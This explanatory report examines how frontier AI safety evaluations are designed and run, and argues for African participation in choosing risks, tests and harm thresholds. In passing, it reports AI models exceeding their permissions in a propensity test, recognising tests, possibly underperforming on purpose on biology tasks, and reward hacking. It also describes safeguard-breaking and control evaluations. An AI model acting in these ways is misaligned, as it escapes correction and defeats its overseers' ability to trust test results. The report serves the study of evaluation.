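# African participation in designing and running frontier AI safety evaluations

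## What are frontier AI safety evaluations, and who designs and runs them?

A frontier AI safety evaluation is a systematic test of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The evaluator starts from a way serious harm could happen, works backwards, and checks whether the model could contribute to it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide who may use it and under what restrictions. A few independent organisations and government institutes run their own tests. People in African countries use the same models, but Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that most of the tests come from Western settings.

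Ireri and colleagues, most of whom work at the ILINA Program or the University of Cape Town, define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are examples of frontier models from late 2026. The models that qualify change with every generation, so a test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones a year ago may now be too easy to distinguish them.

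### How an evaluation works

OpenAI's tests of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, show the steps in an evaluation. The evaluator starts with a harm, in this case a large cyberattack on critical systems, and then traces a risk pathway, the chain of conditions and events that leads from a source of danger to harm. An attacker has to find a flaw in a defended system, write code that exploits it and carry out the attack, and at each point a model might supply a skill the attacker lacks.

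Developers next set a threshold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. The company calls this a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's equivalent threshold for hacking is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

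Evaluators can't test a model's ability to cause harm on a working power grid, so they write tasks that stand in for real attacks. One set, ExploitBench, gives the model known software vulnerabilities to turn into working exploits. OpenAI ran it with the production safeguards switched off to learn the most the model could do. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* (2026). Google DeepMind likewise gives models extra software tools and computing time during tests, because it expects real users to do the same.

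The next step is to grade the output. Exploits are easy to grade because they either work or fail. Open-ended answers, such as advice on a laboratory procedure, need an expert or a second language model to grade them. Evaluators call the second method LLM-as-a-judge.

The last step is deciding whether and how to release the model. Experts working with Astra also found that it could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them into a working attack. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level but still released it, first to a limited set of organisations and then widely, in a version that refuses advanced requests such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. A high score on a dangerous capability may therefore change the conditions of a release without stopping it.

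Evaluators know that test scores only approximate a model's abilities. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of those abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, since better tools and prompting could draw out more. OpenAI also accepts that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish that a model has it.

The initial choice of which pathways to harm to evaluate matters more than any of this. Google DeepMind considers the risk of releasing a model acceptable if the model reaches none of its capability levels. That is sound if the company has identified the pathways that matter, and it says it keeps looking for others. But a pathway nobody has identified has no threshold, task or score, so the model is released without being tested for it.

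### Four kinds of test

ExploitBench is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when pushed to its best performance. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do by default when it has a choice. OpenAI built one by recreating an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and checking whether the model would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. Astra behaved better on this test despite being the more dangerous of the two models by ExploitBench's measure.

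Propensity results are less reliable when a model recognises a test, because it may then behave differently. This problem is growing, as OpenAI reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the newer model also held back on some biology tasks, which would make capability scores unreliable too. This suspicion is based on uneven scores, and the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

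Safeguard tests examine the measures that developers add to stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals and filters. The tester plays the attacker and records how much work it takes to get a forbidden answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Ireri and colleagues also describe control evaluations, in which the tester checks whether safety measures hold when the model itself tries to get around them.

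Testers can run all of these alone in a laboratory. Contextual evaluations also examine the people involved and the setting. If a clinic gives its nurses a model that advises on treatment, a test of the model alone would check whether the advice is correct. A contextual test would also check whether the nurses follow the advice when it is wrong, and what happens to patients when the internet connection fails halfway through. A related method is the uplift study, which estimates how much a model adds to what a malicious person could do without it. The British institute planned such studies under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute.

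The distinction affects where testing has to happen. An evaluator can measure a model's skill at writing exploits from anywhere with a good internet connection, but finding out whether nurses in a particular clinic over-trust a model requires testing in that clinic or a very similar one.

### Which risks the developers test for

Developers publish frameworks that describe the severe risks they test for, and they revise these frameworks often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, so a paper from early 2026 may describe thresholds that no longer apply.

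Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets the higher one if a well-funded team could use it, instead of recruiting one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, to develop and deploy a new weapon. A third threshold covers misaligned AI systems, meaning those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, if they have enough access and skill to carry out sabotage. The last covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For now Anthropic tests for that only in AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other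 dangers sooner.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a joint category of automated AI research and misalignment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release may handle it better than testing beforehand.

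These lists overlap heavily, and all the risks on them apply to Africa too. A pandemic that began with an engineered pathogen, for example, would spread across borders. Still, the details show whose circumstances the drafters had in mind. OpenAI's upper cyber tiers refer to attacks on "hardened" or "reasonably hardened" targets, so a model that could break only poorly defended systems might stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic expects its sabotage scenario to apply first inside major AI companies, and later to government and other high-stakes settings. OpenAI may also draw on academics, independent experts and industry bodies when it chooses which risks to cover, but it names only two public authorities, the US government and the European Commission, and groups the rest as "other government agencies".

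### Who does the testing

Companies test their own models first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Most are American. Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have one each, and Africa has none. Nine of the twelve policies address how often to evaluate models, and seven address how to draw out a model's full capabilities.

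METR is the best-known independent evaluator. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free usage. Other evaluators specialise in particular risks. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published biology results from SecureBio and Sequitur Research and hacking results from Irregular, alongside results from the British institute.

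The outside testers got different results. As thezvi read the company's report, OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, Sequitur found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains on some measures and losses on others. On hacking, the British institute placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular saw no improvement over the model's predecessor. Capable testers can evidently reach different conclusions about the same danger in the same model, which is a reason to want several of them. It is a weaker reason to want testers in new places, because these specialists were all working on risks that OpenAI already tracked.

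The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before and after deployment and passes its findings to the companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute has argued that independent evaluators are free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to evaluate. Only a handful of countries have an AI safety institute. An international network that includes Kenya has linked such bodies since November 2024. Governments can also influence a release without running tests themselves. OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners because the US government, which had seen the models' capabilities in advance, asked it to.

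### Evaluations in law

The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks companies first adopted voluntarily served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB-53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework with the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as Ireri and colleagues describe it, requires a safety protocol that explains in detail how the developer tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

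The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out how they can assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its published framework under the Californian law and the public summary that the European code calls for. One set of tests can therefore satisfy regulators in both California and the EU, and if the tests omit a risk, it may be missing from the evidence both regulators receive.

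### Frontier AI in African countries

More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but estimated rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America remain below 10%, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Even a 5% rate in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million inhabitants, would mean over ten million users.

User counts also understate exposure, because a patient can depend on a hospital's AI system without using it. Ireri and colleagues report growing use in key sectors, especially healthcare, and a steady stream of new national AI policies to guide it. They worry most about frontier systems becoming part of under-resourced, tightly interdependent infrastructure, where one failure can cause others.

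They call the difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use the portability gap. This gap need not be dangerous. Some results from a laboratory in London or San Francisco may hold equally well in a hospital in Kisumu, and repeating those tests would waste scarce money and skill. When results do not hold, someone has to know the local conditions well enough to notice. The practical questions are whether African evaluators should choose the risks, write the tests, run them and judge the results, and which routes to severe harm they would test if they did.

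## Which severe harms could tests designed elsewhere miss?

A model can pass every laboratory test and still contribute to a disaster, because the disaster may also depend on the power supply, the staff on duty and whether anyone can catch a mistake. To explain how tests miss such disasters, Ireri and colleagues start with a theory, taken from research on algorithms in courtrooms, of why results from one setting fail to hold in another.

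### Two traps for test designers

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes that computer scientists make when they try to build fair algorithms, two of which matter here. One is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. Suppose a company sells software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The company may guarantee that, at certain cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, the difference in treatment between racial groups will stay below some percentage. But defendants care about whether they go home, pay bail or stay in jail, and the software alone doesn't decide that. Judges receive the score as a recommendation, which they follow in some cases and ignore in others. If their departures from it are biased, the guarantee may be worthless.

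The portability trap is the failure to see that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or hurt people in another. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, so they group problems by the type of calculation involved. An algorithm that sorts cases into two groups then seems equally suited to predicting repeat offending, predicting loan defaults and choosing whom to hire. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two court districts may differ too much for one system to serve both. They also doubt that standard statistical methods for adapting a model to new data solve the problem, because those methods treat a new setting only as a change in the data.

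Both traps concern tools, and Ireri and colleagues extend them to tests. An evaluator who grades only a model's medical advice leaves out the nurse, just as the software company left out the judge. A developer who runs that test in a well-equipped hospital and relies on the result in a rural clinic also falls into the portability trap. The extension is sound wherever a result depends on the people and equipment around the model. It also makes the remedy harder, because tailoring a system to one court makes it less suitable for another. Similarly, a test tailored to a clinic in Nairobi may not show how a model would perform in a clinic in Niamey.

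Evaluators can't solve this problem by testing everything. In a review that Ireri and colleagues quote, Grey and Segerie ask how testers who can explore only 0.001% of a model's possible interactions could know they had found the most dangerous ones. The percentage is illustrative, not measured. Ireri and colleagues answer that testers can't know, so they should cover more of those interactions and include African conditions among them, but testers would still have to decide which African conditions to test.

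### How to recognise a severe risk

Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause a loss equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what it produces in a year. They separate the factors that lead to such an outcome into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do harm), and exposure (the people and systems it can reach).

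Healthcare shows how hazard, vulnerability and exposure combine. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to ease the shortage of health workers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model in these clinics tends to mistake the early signs of a dangerous infection for a milder illness, and that the nurses using it have no doctor to consult and no laboratory to test samples. The model's mistake is the hazard, the lack of a doctor or laboratory is the vulnerability, and the exposure is every patient with that infection who visits one of the clinics. An average of two extra deaths per clinic over a few months would total 2,000, enough to meet the threshold, but staff at any one clinic might notice nothing unusual. Doctors misdiagnose infections too,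 but a thousand doctors are unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same season, whereas a model used in every clinic could repeat its mistake in all of them.

The model would make the same mistake in a London hospital, but a second doctor or a blood test would probably catch it there. An evaluator who measured only how often the model made the mistake would give both places the same score.

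Ireri and colleagues add two conditions to keep the category small. Amplification means that frontier AI makes an existing danger much worse, to the point that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without the AI. This "but for" test comes from liability law. They use it because money for evaluations is scarce and should go where removing the AI would remove the harm. Suddenness means that the harm breaks with the ordinary course of events and arrives too fast for people and governments to cope. A thousand deaths over a decade would count as a social effect of AI, to be studied by other methods.

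An evaluator can then start from a past disaster, map the hazard, vulnerability and exposure behind it, and ask whether a frontier model could have made it much larger. If so, the evaluator describes the threat in detail and designs a test for it. The scheme mostly treats AI as something that worsens existing dangers. For dangers from misaligned models, Ireri and colleagues expect African conditions to expose failures that could happen anywhere, and they doubt that those conditions create new kinds of failure.

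### Electricity and health workers

Ireri and colleagues claim that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. They cite the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, which instead says that 15% of facilities have no connection and that 40% of the connected ones get a reliable supply. That would be 34% of all facilities. The original figure comes from *Energizing Health* (2023), a joint report by SEforALL, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank and the International Renewable Energy Agency. There it covers all facilities, but only in the region's low- and lower-middle-income countries, and draws on national surveys from 2015 to 2022.

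SEforALL counts about 166,720 health facilities in 41 countries. At least 25,000 have no electricity and at least 68,350 have an unreliable supply, so at most 44% have steady power. IRENA and SELCO Foundation's *Electrification with renewables* (2025) puts the share at 28%. About half of hospitals have reliable power, a higher share than among small clinics. The exact percentage is uncertain, but by every estimate most facilities lack a dependable supply.

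SEforALL also offers some of the best evidence that equipment designed elsewhere fails in practice. Makers of medical devices usually assume a steady electricity supply, and unreliable power causes an estimated one third of device failures worldwide. In sub-Saharan Africa, almost 70% of medical equipment went unused because of poor purchasing, a lack of training and weak technical support. Many of those machines had presumably passed safety tests in their countries of origin.

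When an AI system doesn't suit local conditions, the most common result may be that nobody uses it, which is wasteful but rarely catastrophic. Severe harm requires a country to have enough electricity and connectivity to come to depend on AI, but too little backup to manage when the AI fails. That combination may be more common in fast-adopting countries such as Kenya than in the poorest ones, so those with the worst infrastructure don't necessarily face the greatest AI risk.

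Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, according to Ireri and colleagues, against the 4.45 that the WHO considers necessary for universal health coverage. The 1.55 figure comes from Ahmat and colleagues (2022) and describes 2018. *State of the health workforce in the WHO African Region* (Asamani, Bediakon and colleagues, 2024) found 2.7 per 1,000 in 2022, but part of the increase comes from also counting dentists and pharmacists and from better reporting by countries. The region is still well below the WHO's figure. *Estimating the threshold of health workforce densities towards universal health coverage* cautions that no such threshold is foolproof, because the data are patchy and the methods vary.

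Countries vary widely around the average. Asamani and colleagues report 0.24 of these workers per 1,000 people in Niger, 7.8 in South Africa and 24 in Seychelles, a hundredfold range. A test built around "African staffing levels" would fit hardly any country, so an evaluator would have to choose a country, and probably a type of clinic.

Staff shortages also make harm harder to judge. Fewer people are available to catch a model's mistakes, but without the model some patients would get no advice at all. Ireri and colleagues define risk as the probability of an outcome worse than the status quo, so the model should be compared with the care those patients would otherwise receive, however poor. Comparing it only with a good doctor could lead evaluators to reject a tool that saves lives on balance.

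The data behind medical models raise a similar problem. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them caused by infectious diseases, yet only about 1% of the world's health data comes from the continent. Ireri and colleagues argue that African doctors, who also learn from foreign research in medical school, adjust as they treat local patients, whereas a model may not adjust without deliberate retraining. This is a good reason to check models against local cases, but it doesn't show that their errors would kill thousands.

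### How one failure spreads

When some services fail, such as electricity, water and emergency care, people are harmed directly. Other services matter because more services depend on them. Ireri and colleagues think many African systems are critical in both ways and have little slack. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time, and a fault in the grid quickly spreads to everything connected to it.

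Kenya had such a cascade when its longest national blackout began on 25 August 2023 and lasted more than 24 hours. The World Resources Institute describes hundreds of people stranded in the dark at Nairobi's main airport. Suppliers threw away unrefrigerated milk, fish and meat, small businesses closed, and some hospitals ran diesel generators to power life-saving equipment. Top Care Nursing Home, a hospital on the edge of Nairobi, stayed open throughout on solar panels and batteries, and neighbours came in to charge their phones.

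The cause was still unknown when the institute wrote about the blackout, so it is evidence about dependence, not about AI. A model could start such a chain by helping an attacker shut down the grid or by giving grid operators bad advice. It could also make the consequences worse. If hospitals had replaced their paper system for sorting urgent patients with a model that runs on distant servers, they would lose the model in a blackout just as patients arrived from clinics that had closed. A laboratory tester would see a lost connection and no dangerous output, and might record no safety failure.

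Nobody has shown how likely such a sequence is. The blackout shows how an outsider could overestimate or underestimate it, since someone working from national grid statistics would have wrongly marked Top Care as vulnerable. Staff who live with frequent power cuts may also have coping routines that staff in better-supplied hospitals have never needed. An evaluator has to find out which services depend on each other and which have arranged to run independently.

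### Harm to people who are offline

Low internet use might seem to protect people from AI. Ireri and colleagues describe two ways in which it doesn't.

People can suffer from decisions that someone else makes with a model. For example, a foreign lender or aid agency might use one to decide which districts get credit or food. Residents of the other districts would see only that the help had gone elsewhere, and could hardly complain about a system they had never heard of. Monitoring the model's conversations might not reveal the harm, because the user would be an official abroad who was satisfied with the answer.

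AI-generated falsehoods can also spread offline. Someone could ask a model for a rumour tailored to a local ethnic quarrel, then broadcast it on the radio or send it by SMS, and listeners could pass it on by word of mouth. The hazard is a person who wants violence and can now produce incitement cheaply and in quantity. The vulnerability is an existing grievance with few fact-checkers to answer the rumour, and the exposure is everyone within range of the transmitter. Ireri and colleagues consider conflict zones especially dangerous because they contain many potential attackers and few working institutions to stop them.

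Evaluators can test only part of the pathway from incitement to deaths. They can ask a model to write incitement and record whether it refuses, and people who know the quarrel can judge how inflammatory the text is. But evaluators can't broadcast the text to find out whether it leads to deaths, so they have to estimate this final and most important step from past violence and local knowledge. That estimate will be much less certain than the test result.

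### The malaria campaign

Ireri and colleagues draw an analogy with the WHO's malaria eradication programme of 1955 to 1969, which relied mainly on spraying the insecticide DDT inside houses. The programme eliminated the disease in many countries but failed in others. They say planners concentrated on the hazard, which was the same everywhere, and neglected Africa's weaker public health services and far larger number of people at risk.

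Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, explain how the programme's planners came to trust a single method. Early local successes convinced them that they already knew all they needed to know. They tried to prevent any departure from the central plan, abandoned older measures such as draining marshes, and preferred newly trained staff because experienced malariologists kept wanting to modify the strategy. International funds went only to countries that accepted the goal and the method.

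Numerical thresholds also caused trouble. An expert committee proposed that a country could stop blanket spraying once annual malaria infections fell below 0.5 per 1,000 people, later tightened to 0.1, and once it met targets for blood testing. The committee insisted that local experience should also guide the decision, but managers quickly adopted the numbers as the rule for moving to the next phase. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training, the surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening signs before an epidemic broke out in 1968. A developer who releases a model because it scored below a capability threshold runs a similar risk if nobody checks whether the threshold suits the places where the model will be used.

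The analogy is weakest for Africa itself. Ireri and colleagues list the continent among the places where the campaign failed, but *The Global Health System* notes that the campaign excluded much of sub-Saharan Africa from the outset. *Analysing malaria events from 1840 to 2020* adds that the founding resolution left Africa out. *A sticky situation* attributes the limited African effort to operational and technical concerns, and critics had objected in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. The African lesson is therefore mainly about planners setting a region aside as too difficult, and less about a foreign method failing there. This may be the better parallel for AI, since developers are releasing models in Africa without having designed many tests for the continent.

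Better local knowledge might not have saved the malaria campaign. Mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides and the parasite to drugs, and in 1963 the United States stopped the contributions that had made up more than 85% of a special WHO fund. The later smallpox programme provides some support for flexibility. Its planners issued principles and examples instead of directives, let each country fit the work to its own health system and continued research. The programme succeeded, though Nájera and colleagues stress that the two diseases are very different. Health workers could also discover that a malaria plan was failing by counting cases, whereas evaluators have no comparable count for severe AI harm.

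### How large a harm counts as severe

Ireri and colleagues based their death threshold on four African atrocities and political crises. Attacks in Axum, Ethiopia, killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in November 2020. Boko Haram fighters reportedly killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days. At least 3,000 people died over five months in the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, and between 700 and 1,000 died within a year in Burundi's 2015 crisis.

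They concluded that critical harm should include thousands of deaths or grave injuries over months, or hundreds within weeks. Burundi's crisis would probably meet neither threshold. The definition they finally recommend to evaluators omits the second threshold, so anyone who copied it would leave out a massacre on the scale of Axum.

Developers and legislators have drawn the line in other places:

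| Source of the threshold | Deaths or injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| New York's RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| California's SB-53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
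| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's GDP |

Ireri and colleagues use the original RAISE Act figures, which are out of date. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" and removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

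The low death thresholds in these laws can be misleading, because for many African pathways the kind of incident covered matters more than the number of deaths. Under the amendment published by the New York State Senate, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level assistance with certain weapons. The 2,000 deaths in the clinic example are forty times the legal threshold of fifty, but misdiagnoses scattered across a thousand clinics would probably not count as a single incident, and bad medical advice is not the kind of conduct the legislators had in mind.

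The economic thresholds are easier to compare, because the same sum means very different things in different economies:

| Country | GDP | 5% of GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 0.03% | 6% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 0.8% | 154% |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 122% | 24,000% |

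Ireri and colleagues reckon that Britain could withstand a $200 billion loss by using up its $175 billion of foreign reserves and borrowing the remaining $25 billion. Kenya has about $10 billion in reserves, and the same loss would cause an existential crisis, with a possible currency collapse and an international bailout lasting decades. The comparison is crude, because governments don't pay for disasters by emptying their reserves, but the difference between the two countries is so large that a more careful calculation would still show a gap.

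For Britain, the 5% rule gives $180 billion, close to the developers' own figure, so the rule can be read as their standard adjusted for the size of the economy. Without that adjustment, an attack that cost Kenya $6.5 billion would not count as severe on economic grounds, nor would one that cost it a whole year's output.

The state laws set their threshold at $1 billion, which is 5% of a $20 billion economy. In any larger economy, including Kenya's, this is lower than the threshold Ireri and colleagues propose, so their rule is more protective only in economies smaller than $20 billion. The case for relative thresholds is strong against the companies' figures but much weaker against the laws.

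A low threshold can also include too many events. In São Tomé and Príncipe, one failed government contract or a run of online fraud might cost $41 million. The "but for" rule would remove many such events, but a small team of evaluators could still face a long list. Ireri and colleagues accept that the 5% figure is debatable and would adjust it if it missed extreme cases, but they don't discuss what to do if it includes too many. Counting by country also misses some harms that cross borders. A failure that cost ten neighbouring countries 3% of GDP each would not count as severe in any of them.

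Ireri and colleagues scale the threshold for economic losses to the size of the country, because a small economy has less to recover with, but they keep the threshold for deaths fixed. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe, which has roughly 230,000 people, and about 0.001% of Nigeria's. A small country with few hospitals also has less capacity to treat the injured. The argument for a fixed number is that a life counts equally everywhere, and a purely proportional threshold would require far more deaths in Nigeria before they counted as a catastrophe. Evaluators could use whichever is lower, the fixed number or a set share of the population, which would lower the threshold for small countries without raising it for large ones.

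### Harms outside the definition

Ireri and colleagues base their pathways to severe harm on infrastructure, past violence and the general abilities of models. They ran no tests and cite no case in which frontier AI caused harm on the scale they define. Their pathways are therefore proposals for what to test, and an evaluator may find that a given model adds little to a given danger. The lack of past cases is no reason to dismiss the pathways, because the purpose of testing is to find catastrophic dangers before they cause harm.

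There is least evidence for the harms that meet the definition, since the best-documented ones mostly fall outside it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) lists electoral disinformation, algorithmic bias, misuse of surveillance and job losses among the harms already emerging in Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also warns of large-scale disruption to labour markets and the manipulation of public opinion. Job losses usually build up too slowly to count as sudden, and politicians manipulated opinion long before they had frontier models.

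*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the AI safety field's idea of catastrophe leaves out much of what Black communities suffer. It also reports finding no attempts to address anti-Black racism in the AI safety literature. A harm threshold set in proportion to GDP partly addresses the objection, because losses in poor countries would be more likely to count. But it would still measure harm in casualties and financial losses, so it would miss years of biased policing or lending.

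The "but for" rule can misclassify even mass killing. Suppose a conflict would kill 3,000 people without AI and 6,000 with it. Both death tolls cross the threshold, so on a strict reading the AI is not necessary and the risk does not count as severe, even though the additional deaths would meet the threshold by themselves. The rule should apply to the extra harm, not the total. Legislators in California and New York avoided the problem by asking only whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

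The rule also requires that the harm depend on frontier AI in particular. If an older, freely available model could write the radio script just as well, removing the frontier model would change nothing, so the rule would exclude this pathway. That is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a new model, but it would be strange for a government trying to prevent a massacre, which has reason to worry about both models. Evidence is also hard to get, because an uplift study can measure how much a model helps one person but can't show how a civil war would have gone without it.

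Ireri and colleagues concede that their method, which works backwards from known disasters, will miss new kinds of harm, and they invite others to fill the gap. The gap may be wide, because all four crises they based their death threshold on involved political or armed violence. An evaluator who started from those crises would think of incitement and targeting long before many clinics following the same wrong advice.

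## If dangerous capabilities are the same everywhere, what does local testing add?

A model that can turn a software flaw into a working exploit, or give advice on making a pathogen, can do so as easily for a user in Nairobi as for one in San Francisco, because both are using the same model. One well-equipped team can therefore measure these abilities for everyone, and a second team in Kenya would spend a lot of money to get much the same result. Few people in Africa have the training to run such tests, and they could instead do work that no foreign team will do, such as securing the networks of Kenyan hospitals.

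Supporters of African evaluation accept much of this. Segun and colleagues, in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, call the risks of frontier models universal, though unequal in their distribution and impact, but still want African institutions to work on them. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect advanced AI to do disproportionately severe harm in Africa and conclude that the region needs its own experts. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* makes a similar argument based on African countries' vulnerability.

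A good answer to this objection would show that the shared team is likely to miss something or keep its results to itself. A country's greater vulnerability isn't enough on its own. If an engineered pathogen would kill more people in a country with few hospitals, that country has a reason to spend more on hospitals and disease surveillance, but repeating the pathogen test there wouldn't protect anyone.

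The second possibility is real. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. A country that relies on one foreign team also relies on that team's access and its willingness to publish. This is a good reason to have more independent evaluators, but they could work anywhere, and publishing results more fully would cost less than building a new laboratory.

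African evaluators can help to measure universal dangers. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI prompted a system called Moremi Bio Agent to design toxic substances without safety guardrails and found significant potential for misuse. The result would presumably have been the same in any country, so it is evidence of African skill but not of a need to test in Africa.

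### Is there an African form of misalignment?

Ireri and colleagues apply the universality argument to misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intent. Training a model is a very large optimisation problem in which developers choose a function that scores the model's outputs, then adjust its internal settings to improve the score. A distinctively African form of misalignment would have to come from the optimisation method, the model's architecture or the data.

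The method of optimisation is the same everywhere, and it can cause reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For instance, a medical model that learns from patients' ratings might learn to reassure them when it should send them to hospital. Ireri and colleagues point out that a model will exploit a flawed measure in Lagos as well as in London.

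African developers use the same architectures, or mathematical designs, as everyone else, chiefly the transformer, on which most language models run. Every architecture favours some patterns over others, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matched the intended one during training and competently pursues it even when the two require different actions. For example, a model trained to manage a hospital queue using records in which the sickest patients always arrived by ambulance may learn to put ambulance arrivals first, and nobody will notice until it is used in a district without ambulances.

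Data is the hardest case because it strongly influences how a model behaves, and values, preferences and living conditions in Africa differ from those behind most training data. Ireri and colleagues reply that every real dataset is a sample from one "true" distribution of humanity. They argue that people everywhere share the same basic needs and abilities, so African data is a subset of that distribution that overlaps with Western data in many areas and diverges in others. They apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset), which they say only recombines elements of that distribution.

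They argue that the remaining differences cause distributional shift, a gap between a model's training data and the situations in which it is used. The shift reveals a fault that the model already had, as the district without ambulances does. They conclude that African settings are more likely to expose universal failures than to create new ones, and that the consequences may be worse there. Like the argument from vulnerability, the claim about consequences doesn't help decide where to test. The claim about exposure does help, but it depends on the data step.

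### How a universal fault can escape a test

The claim that all human data come from one distribution is true almost by definition, because anyone can pool several sources of data, give each a weight and call the result a single distribution. The claim is therefore of very little use for predicting how a model will perform on a small part of the pool.

Suppose that African cases make up 1% of the pool, roughly Africa's share of the world's health data, and that the model fails on 50% of them and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.48%. A developer who saw only that figure would think the model was good, even though it gets half of the African cases wrong. Training that aims only to reduce the average error has the same weakness, because fixing the African cases lowers the average only a little.

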